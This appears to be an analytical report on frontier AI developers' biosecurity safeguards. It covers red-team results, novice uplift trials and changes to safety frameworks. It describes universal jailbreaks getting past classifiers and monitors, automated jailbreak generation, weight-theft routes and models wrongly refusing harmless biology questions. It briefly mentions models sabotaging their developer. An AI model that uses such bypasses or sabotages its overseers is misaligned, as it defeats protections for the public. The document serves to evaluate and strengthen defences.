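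The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company much longer to notice and cut the connection. A chatbot's replies contain far less data than its weights, so a company can set a low limit without disrupting the service much. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

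Anthropic didn't design these controls to stop a state that specifically targets the company, or an insider who already has access to the systems that process the weights.

OpenAI reported similar access restrictions, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, and a programme for insider threats, but gave few details. Google's security already met SL2, the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL2 is meant to stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort. That seems less demanding than Anthropic's target, which includes protection against organised cybercrime groups.

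### What testers got past in 2025

The table lists the main published results of attempts to defeat the safeguards. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and Gray Swan is a company that runs red-teaming contests.

| System | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier chemical weapons classifiers | 339 people who got past the first question | 4 answered all eight questions |
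| ChatGPT agent | 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 16 of 179 submissions above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI, 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| ChatGPT agent, early versions | UK AI Security Institute | 7 universal attacks, all patched |
| GPT-5 | 19 biology PhDs, about 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of practical use |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan, 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
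| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | 1 jailbreak past every layer |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's red teams | No figures published |

These counts can't be used to rank the systems by safety, because the testers had different tasks, skills and amounts of time. The 16 submissions also don't mean that 9% of attacks on ChatGPT agent worked, because testers submitted only conversations they considered unsafe or worth a second look, and some of the 16 turned out to contain allowed material. OpenAI patched the rest before release.

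The seven universal attacks are more serious. The institute had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the text of OpenAI's content policy and the monitors' reasoning. But OpenAI needed four rounds of testing and patching to deal with the attacks, so its first version had serious gaps.

Most of the GPT-5 results are reassuring. OpenAI's output monitor would have blocked the three practically useful jailbreaks and 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed from Gray Swan's contest. The other two were grading errors. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found one possible way past the monitors, but it made the answers much worse.

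The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5 is more worrying, because it got past every layer of safeguards and OpenAI was still patching the problem when it published the system card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off many warnings and eventually be banned. That argument is good for people who develop a jailbreak themselves, but weaker for people who receive a finished one, because they don't have to make all the failed attempts.

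Anthropic's four successful testers each spent at least 33 hours on the attack, and 50 on average. The classifiers protecting Opus 4 were smaller than the ones these testers beat and were designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they could have been easier to defeat. Automated tests suggested they weren't, since the version Anthropic prepared for release blocked 98.3% of a set of effective attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for a previous version that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. However, these tests can only include attacks that someone has already invented.

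The same version blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. Both sets deliberately leave out the most hazardous questions, so a well-targeted classifier should let many of the remaining ones through. This version blocked everything in a set taken from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack.

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. In its trial with 24 novices, one group had the safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. This group's plans for obtaining a virus were no better than those of the group with only internet search, despite an extra day to work on them, and significantly worse than those of the group using a model without safeguards. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much worse, but with only eight people per group, the trial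 could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warned against assuming that every jailbreak has this effect.

Later government testing made Anthropic's safeguards look less secure. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which Anthropic published that September, reports that American and British testers found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks, but gives no total. One jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that weakness.

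### OpenAI's quiz for novices

OpenAI also tested whether beginners could get dangerous information from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and gave them at least a day to get used to the agent. Each person then took two one-hour quizzes on producing a biological weapon, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no AI model, and for the other they could also use the agent.

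| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, so the agent's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin quiz, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on the anthrax quiz.

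OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 points on the abrin quiz. It tested whether the effect exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 on the abrin quiz and 0.99 on the anthrax quiz. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6 standard deviations, scores this low would have occurred only about 5% and 1% of the time, respectively, which is evidence against a large effect. But the results are fully compatible with a smaller effect, such as a gain of 10 points on the abrin quiz.

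OpenAI later cited the study as evidence of a low risk that users could extract dangerous information bit by bit, and wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The study couldn't show that the risk was low, because a one-hour quiz is a poor test of what someone could learn by collecting small pieces of information over weeks or months. OpenAI repeated the argument for GPT-5, a different model.

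Because the safeguards were on, the quiz also can't show that ChatGPT agent was below the High capability threshold. To show that, OpenAI would have had to give novices the helpful-only version, as Anthropic did in its trial.

### How the safeguards have held since

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the best protections had improved. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, an expert using a publicly known method needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading system. Defeating those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

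Its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This result weakens the hope, raised by Anthropic's small trial, that jailbroken answers will usually be too poor to use.

Protection was also uneven across types of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that defeating one model's biological safeguards took about five hours, while getting other harmful content from the same model took 10 minutes. Companies had evidently put most of their effort into biology. A model can therefore be well protected against the danger that triggered its safeguards but still easy to misuse in other ways.

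Anthropic has since replaced its first classifiers. The new system starts with a check of Claude's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, which takes little compute. Suspicious conversations go to a more powerful classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on six of them wouldn't count, though it might still help someone a great deal.

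In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program can keep trying long after a human tester would give up, so the results of even 1,700 hours of human testing may overstate how secure a system is. But an automated attack probably involves many failed attempts, which makes monitoring and account bans more important.

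OpenAI has had similar trouble with its cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. This shows that a company can still release a model before outsiders have confirmed that a serious gap is closed, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's biological safeguards were equally weak.

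### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

The first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. The new system increases the computing needed by roughly 1%. Anthropic measured its refusals during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it wrongly refused about 0.05% of harmless requests.

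Averages like these understate the effect on biologists, because most users never ask about pathogens. When Anthropic tested its rapid repair method on a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Closing one gap quickly can therefore make the model less useful to legitimate researchers. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce the problem.

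OpenAI's red-teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. The company hasn't published how often its monitors wrongly block requests in everyday use, and that rate can't be worked out from the precision of 0.647, because the test contained unusually many dangerous and borderline texts. For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reduce overcaution by training the model to give a safe, general answer where possible instead of refusing outright.

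Deep Think also refused some harmless requests and scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe. Google didn't say how much the CBRN safeguards contributed to this, and they may have contributed little.

Exemptions can spare qualified researchers some of these problems. Anthropic lets organisations bypass certain classifiers after checking that the organisations are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. OpenAI planned to give approved researchers detailed answers on dual-use biology while blocking help with weapons, but it was still building the programme when it released GPT-5. Google described no exemptions for Deep Think.

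An attacker who steals an exempt organisation's login key could bypass the classifiers too. Anthropic therefore looks for leaked keys, monitors how exempt customers use its models and can switch the classifiers back on.

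## How well did the tests measure the danger?

The tests that led to the 2025 precautions mostly measured what models knew and how well they helped people write plans. No company had a laboratory study large enough to show whether this help would bring a novice closer to a working weapon. The first large study, published in 2026, found that the models of mid-2025 helped novices much less in the laboratory than most experts had expected. The precautions may still have been right, because the companies had to decide before anyone had the results.

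### From a quiz to an attack

Inferring danger from a test score takes several steps. A model that answers hard virology questions can presumably help someone write a better plan. A better plan should lead to better laboratory work, and someone who can do the laboratory work is closer to carrying out an attack.

Tests can overstate the danger if novices can't get as much out of a model as testers can. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The questions can also be artificial. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker wouldn't need to find the errors planted in ProtocolQA's procedures, because the correct versions are public.

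A novice with a good written plan may not succeed in the laboratory, because grading the plan doesn't test whether the novice can keep cells from getting contaminated or work out why an experiment failed. To carry out an attack, even a novice who succeeds in the laboratory would also need materials, equipment and a way to release the agent, all without getting caught. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe the necessary laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed." However, many people already have access to one.

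A low score on a question set can therefore be reassuring, but a high one doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

### The virology test that models had already passed

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by SecureBio, is the best example of a test whose results stopped being reassuring. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and often include an image. SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. In the usual format, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

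That average is low because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert will get all five right about 22% of the time. A score of 44%, about the best that any model had achieved by June 2025, requires 85% accuracy on each statement. A model can therefore double the experts' score by being only moderately better at judging each statement.

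Models passed the expert average before any of the safeguards were activated. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the expert average.

Every leading model now beat the experts on the VCT, so comparing models with experts could no longer rule out danger. The test was still useful for comparing models with each other, because none was close to a perfect score.

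Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that every dangerous model passes a test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to 53%, and a fail lowers it to zero. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability only to 10.5%. A fail would still show that a model is harmless, but the leading models no longer fail.

A company could set a higher pass mark, but it would need reason to think that models below the new mark are safe. Nobody knows what VCT score, if any, indicates that a model can guide a novice through real laboratory work.

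### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight companies for Epoch AI in June 2025, a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered the VCT the most informative of the three most common public sets. LAB-Bench wasn't designed to measure dangerous abilities, and many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark reminded them of a science quiz. Models were already near the highest achievable scores on both of these sets.

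Their second criticism was that companies disclosed so little about their other tests that outsiders had to take the results on trust. Some of the missing details, such as the range of possible scores, didn't seem dangerous to publish. Companies also rarely ran each other's tests, so outsiders couldn't tell, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4.

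They also argued that none of the tests fully addressed the strongest sceptics' view that the main obstacles are physical. Doing so would probably take trials in a real laboratory.

The first criticism mostly doesn't apply to the evidence on Opus 4. Anthropic reported ten biological risk tests, compared with four for o3 and o4-mini, and relied mainly on evidence other than question sets. The criticism about secrecy does apply, because readers couldn't see the rubric for the planning trial. The sceptics' objection applies fully, since all the testing took place on paper or on a computer.

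Anthropic ran one small laboratory study in 2024, in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. Access to Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought.

### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a SecureBio article, divides tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience, into several kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as muscle memory. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team that works together. A chatbot might supply some of the expert judgement, but it can't give anyone the physical skill.

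Sceptics think the need for practical laboratory skill protects the public from novices with chatbots. Biological work requires repeated testing in the real world, and a person who can't tell healthy cells from dying ones may not benefit much from better instructions. If the sceptics are right, a model could do very well on every test the companies used in 2025 without making an attack much more likely.

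Jia and colleagues argue that this treats easy and difficult skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems.

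Most of those students had teachers, so their success is weak evidence of how far someone could get alone with a chatbot. The argument also depends on the claim that the simplest route needs no expert judgement, which is hard to check in public because the details would be dangerous to publish. But the distinction between skills is useful, because a model doesn't have to replace years of experience if a few weeks of practice are enough.

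### The wet-lab trial

Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit now called Active Site, ran the first large trial in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and funded it with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. Google DeepMind used the preliminary results in its November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, and the full results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues.

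The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. Together they simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results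 didn't know which participants had used an AI model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a gap just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and got further in most of the intermediate steps. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker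 evidence than a planned analysis.

The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against very large uplift but can't rule out a moderate effect.

The laboratory test could have been easier or harder than a real attempt. The laboratory came fully equipped, participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project, and some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. But participants had only 156 hours, while a determined attacker might have months. Many may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded an image that could have helped a model diagnose a problem. Still, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so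 extra use alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

Experts had expected much higher completion rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of test participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, perhaps because people with laboratory skills underestimate how much they rely on them.

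### Was tacit knowledge the barrier?

The low success rates seem to support the sceptics, but the cell culture result doesn't fit their argument. Researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices can learn some hands-on skills by watching others.

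Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a different problem when they later analysed the cloning task for SecureBio and RAND, using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Before doing any cloning, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list. This step involved reading sequences on a computer, which a model should be able to help with.

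Lack of hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original data suggested. It looked like the main one because 56 people in the model group seemed to have chosen the right fragments, based on the materials they requested, but only 12 of them produced the right DNA. However, many had also requested extra fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

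If all 60 people who requested materials had started with the right fragments and method, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the analysis shows that wrong advice from the models was an obstacle. This matters for later models because developers can fix bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to work with cells.

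### Why novices gained so much more on a computer

Another study from February 2026 found large gains from using AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some used only the internet, while others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for a few, Opus 4.

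The table compares results from the two studies. It gives average scores for the computer tasks and the share of people who succeeded at the laboratory tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
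| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The novices who used models beat the expert average on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate overall with models, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The novices' accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

A likely reason for the gap is that novices with only the internet were at an unusual disadvantage on the computer tasks. SecureBio designed the VCT questions so that a search wouldn't answer them, and people without a model got almost none right. Standard laboratory procedures are much better documented, including in videos, so a model has less to add. Differences between the models probably don't explain much of the gap, because the studies used models from the same period.

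The long virology task supports this explanation. Both groups received the published paper describing the method, and having a model no longer gave an advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper meant participants read the information instead of searching for it. However, this result is less reliable than the others because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

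Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory than on a quiz. A quiz gives credit for each correct answer, but one error in an essential step of an experiment may ruin weeks of work. Small improvements at several steps may therefore produce hardly any additional successes, especially in only eight weeks.

Novices limited what the models could achieve in both studies. On most of the computer tasks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best model alone scored higher than novices using models. The danger could therefore grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models don't improve. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough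 successes to examine it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Participants were answering test questions, which models rarely refuse, and only 11% used Opus 4, so this result doesn't show that the ASL-3 classifiers were easy to defeat.

### What the trial means for the 2025 decisions

Later evidence makes it less likely that the mid-2025 models were dangerous in the way the companies feared. The trial's estimated range of uplift for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62-fold, slightly below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's limit concerned the whole path to a weapon and the trial covered only a few tasks in a well-stocked laboratory. Participants could also switch between models, so the trial can't give a separate figure for Opus 4 or GPT-5.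 But if Anthropic's limit was roughly right, Opus 4 was probably below CBRN-3. Google DeepMind later reached a similar conclusion about Deep Think.

Whether the precautions were reasonable depends on what the companies knew at the time. The trial began five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, and its full results came almost nine months after the release. In the meantime, the tests that used to provide reassurance no longer did, and most specialists expected models to help novices a great deal. The median forecast was that models would more than double the number of people who completed the core tasks. Adding safeguards was the better choice because leaving them out risked a catastrophe, while adding them meant wrongly blocking some questions.

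The trial results didn't remove the worry. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

Waiting for a trial before every release would be impractical. METR's post, written by a co-author of the trial, notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how well the quicker tests work, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

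Releasing models between trials makes sense only if the company can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-5 but not with gpt-oss-120b.

### The models of late 2026

The trial can't show what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models cope better with poorly written questions and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think a new trial could show greater uplift. The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

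Newer models still have trouble with complete procedures. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can design DNA cloning experiments from start to finish. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a workable protocol in 27% of attempts and solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten tries. Its failures were mostly mistakes that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check, and rarely came from missing basic knowledge. A novice might not know how to do such a check.

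Developers are also moving towards tests that look more like real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks on raw experimental data, because tests built from published charts may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own.

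Some of the danger may also come from AI agents that can operate specialised biological software, which the novice trials didn't cover. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use software for designing proteins and predicting how viruses evade the immune system. The agents could often choose a suitable program and run it, though not reliably. Such software normally requires an expert, so an agent that could operate it well would give a novice abilities that practice at the bench would not provide.

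## Did the companies keep to their own rules, and did the rules change?

No public document shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released any of the five models in breach of its safety framework then in force. But Anthropic and Google changed some of their rules around the releases. Anthropic dropped a commitment 52 days before it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. Google rewrote its CBRN threshold 52 days after it launched Deep Think. Google also published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, despite public promises made outside its framework. OpenAI disclosed too little about its security for outsiders to check it.

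### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It would not continue training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests until it had defined those evaluations. The commitment mattered because a company that writes its next set of tests after seeing a model's results may be tempted to set the danger threshold just above those results.

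When Opus 4 came out, the journalist Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had abandoned this promise by treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having published the warning tests for ASL-4.

The launch didn't break the policy in force that day, version 2.2, which contained no such commitment. Anthropic had removed it in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. In the changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels and keeping it would add needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

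Anthropic's spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 rewrite. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team but was speaking for himself, called a version of the charge false for the same reason, and noted that the company had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds before release.

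That answers the claim that Anthropic had no ASL-4 threshold, but Anthropic had promised more than that in 2023. It had promised to settle both the thresholds and the warning tests before continuing training. Anthropic ran ASL-4 tests on Opus 4, but that doesn't show when it had settled on them. It still planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards "in a future update".

The 2023 promise applied once a model triggered the tests, whether or not anyone had confirmed the danger. Anthropic would therefore be making a weak argument if it offered another defence it might use, that Opus 4 never became an ASL-3 model because nobody had established that it crossed the threshold.

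Lovely's word "quietly" is partly fair. On its public page of policy versions, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and didn't mention the dropped promise. To find it, a reader had to open the policy and turn to the changelog at the end. Lovely later amended the article to say that a document linked from that page did discuss the change.

### The security standard, eight days before launch

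The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of the model's weights by several groups, including Anthropic's own employees. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Among insiders, it still covered only "basic" ones, who had no such access.

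Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger behind CBRN-3 is that many people get an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The company also thought relatively few employees could steal the weights. Its threshold on automating AI research requires the same security standard, but there it was worried about models sabotaging the company from the inside, a risk that depends little on theft.

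The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if a thief keeps the model, but much weaker if the thief sells it or posts it online, since a great many novices could then use it without any monitoring. Anthropic also did not say how many employees the new definition excludes. The phrase "can request time-limited access" might describe a handful of engineers or much of the technical staff.

The edit also fits badly with the rest of the standard, which kept organised cybercrime groups in scope. These groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a company that isn't required to stop an employee with access may struggle to stop a criminal using that employee's login.

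Whether Anthropic could have been in breach of its policy before the edit depends on when it found that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. If it found this before 14 May, the stricter standard applied for a while. If it found this later, it did so at most eight days before release, which seems late for such an important decision. Neither possibility proves a breach, because the policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic may have used some. But if the company already met the old standard comfortably, it had little reason to loosen it in the week before launch.

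In November 2025, Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, while Claude's weights sit in data centres that belong to other technology companies. Habryka thought that such a company could extract the weights without much difficulty if its executives wanted to, though at great risk to its business and reputation. An Anthropic representative replied under the post that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but couldn't discuss specific partners.

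The policy required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, but not to publish that documentation, so outsiders can't tell whether the accusation or the denial is correct. The May edit makes the question harder because, if a cloud provider's staff with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, the excluded group could be much larger than the "relatively small number of employees" Anthropic had in mind.

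### What OpenAI disclosed about security

OpenAI's framework requires a model with High capability to have both safeguards against misuse and security controls to prevent theft of the weights. ChatGPT agent was the first model for which OpenAI's case for release depended on its safeguards, which only work while the weights are secure.

In the system card, OpenAI described its security in one general paragraph. It said it had applied the "associated safeguards" for High capability, which might mean only the protections against misuse or also the security controls. Under the framework, the phrase had to cover both. OpenAI probably believed it met the security standard, but it never said so plainly or published enough detail for others to judge.

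OpenAI didn't clearly break a rule by withholding this information. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their commitment to regular outside assessments and audits of their protections against theft, and OpenAI scored highest, with only 50%. OpenAI had also committed to publishing the factors behind its decisions on major releases, a much looser duty than publishing an audit. The High security standard is worded so broadly that a claim to have met it would be almost impossible to disprove.

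Critics could attack Anthropic's definition of an insider because Anthropic had published it with a dated change log. OpenAI published much less for them to examine. The number of public complaints would therefore be a poor measure of which company kept its promises.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card, and that this appeared to violate three sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and to cover its tests for dangerous capabilities in those reports. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May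 2024.

Google answered that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company didn't tell Nolan and Kahn whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, although at the Seoul summit it had promised to explain how outside bodies take part in its risk assessments.

None of these promises was part of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in it to publish test results, only an aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical capability level (CCL) and posed a material risk to public safety. So the delay didn't breach the framework. Google might have argued that an experimental version wasn't a major release, but the company was promoting the model as its most capable yet and the public could already use it.

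The first card appeared in April, and Lovely describes it as light on details. By 9 May, the card included the finding that the March version had reached the cyber alert threshold. Google's framework didn't require new safeguards before release for such an alert, so a prompt report probably wouldn't have made users any safer. But an early warning is useful to outsiders only if they get it early, and this one took up to six weeks to reach them.

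That winter, OpenAI had similarly published the system card for deep research weeks after first releasing the product, according to Nolan and Kahn. The card contained OpenAI's first "on the cusp" warning about biology.

### How Google rewrote its CBRN threshold

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework, with a new definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1. The table compares the new definition with the one in force when Google released Deep Think.

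| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance | Uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| What has to follow | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The definition changed from one based on what a single attacker could do to one based on expected harm to the world, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The two definitions can give different answers about the same model.

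Suppose that 100 poorly resourced people try to build a weapon in a given year. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. A model saves them months of reading and triples their chances, to 3 in 100,000. Under the old definition, there is a good argument that this model has reached the threshold, because it has tripled each attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. But the model adds two expected deaths a year (100 × 2/100,000 × 1,000), which is hard to call harm at severe scale, as the new definition requires.

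The answer also depends on how deadly the assumed weapon is. If a successful attack would kill ten million people, the same small change in probability adds 20,000 expected deaths, and the model probably exceeds the new threshold too.

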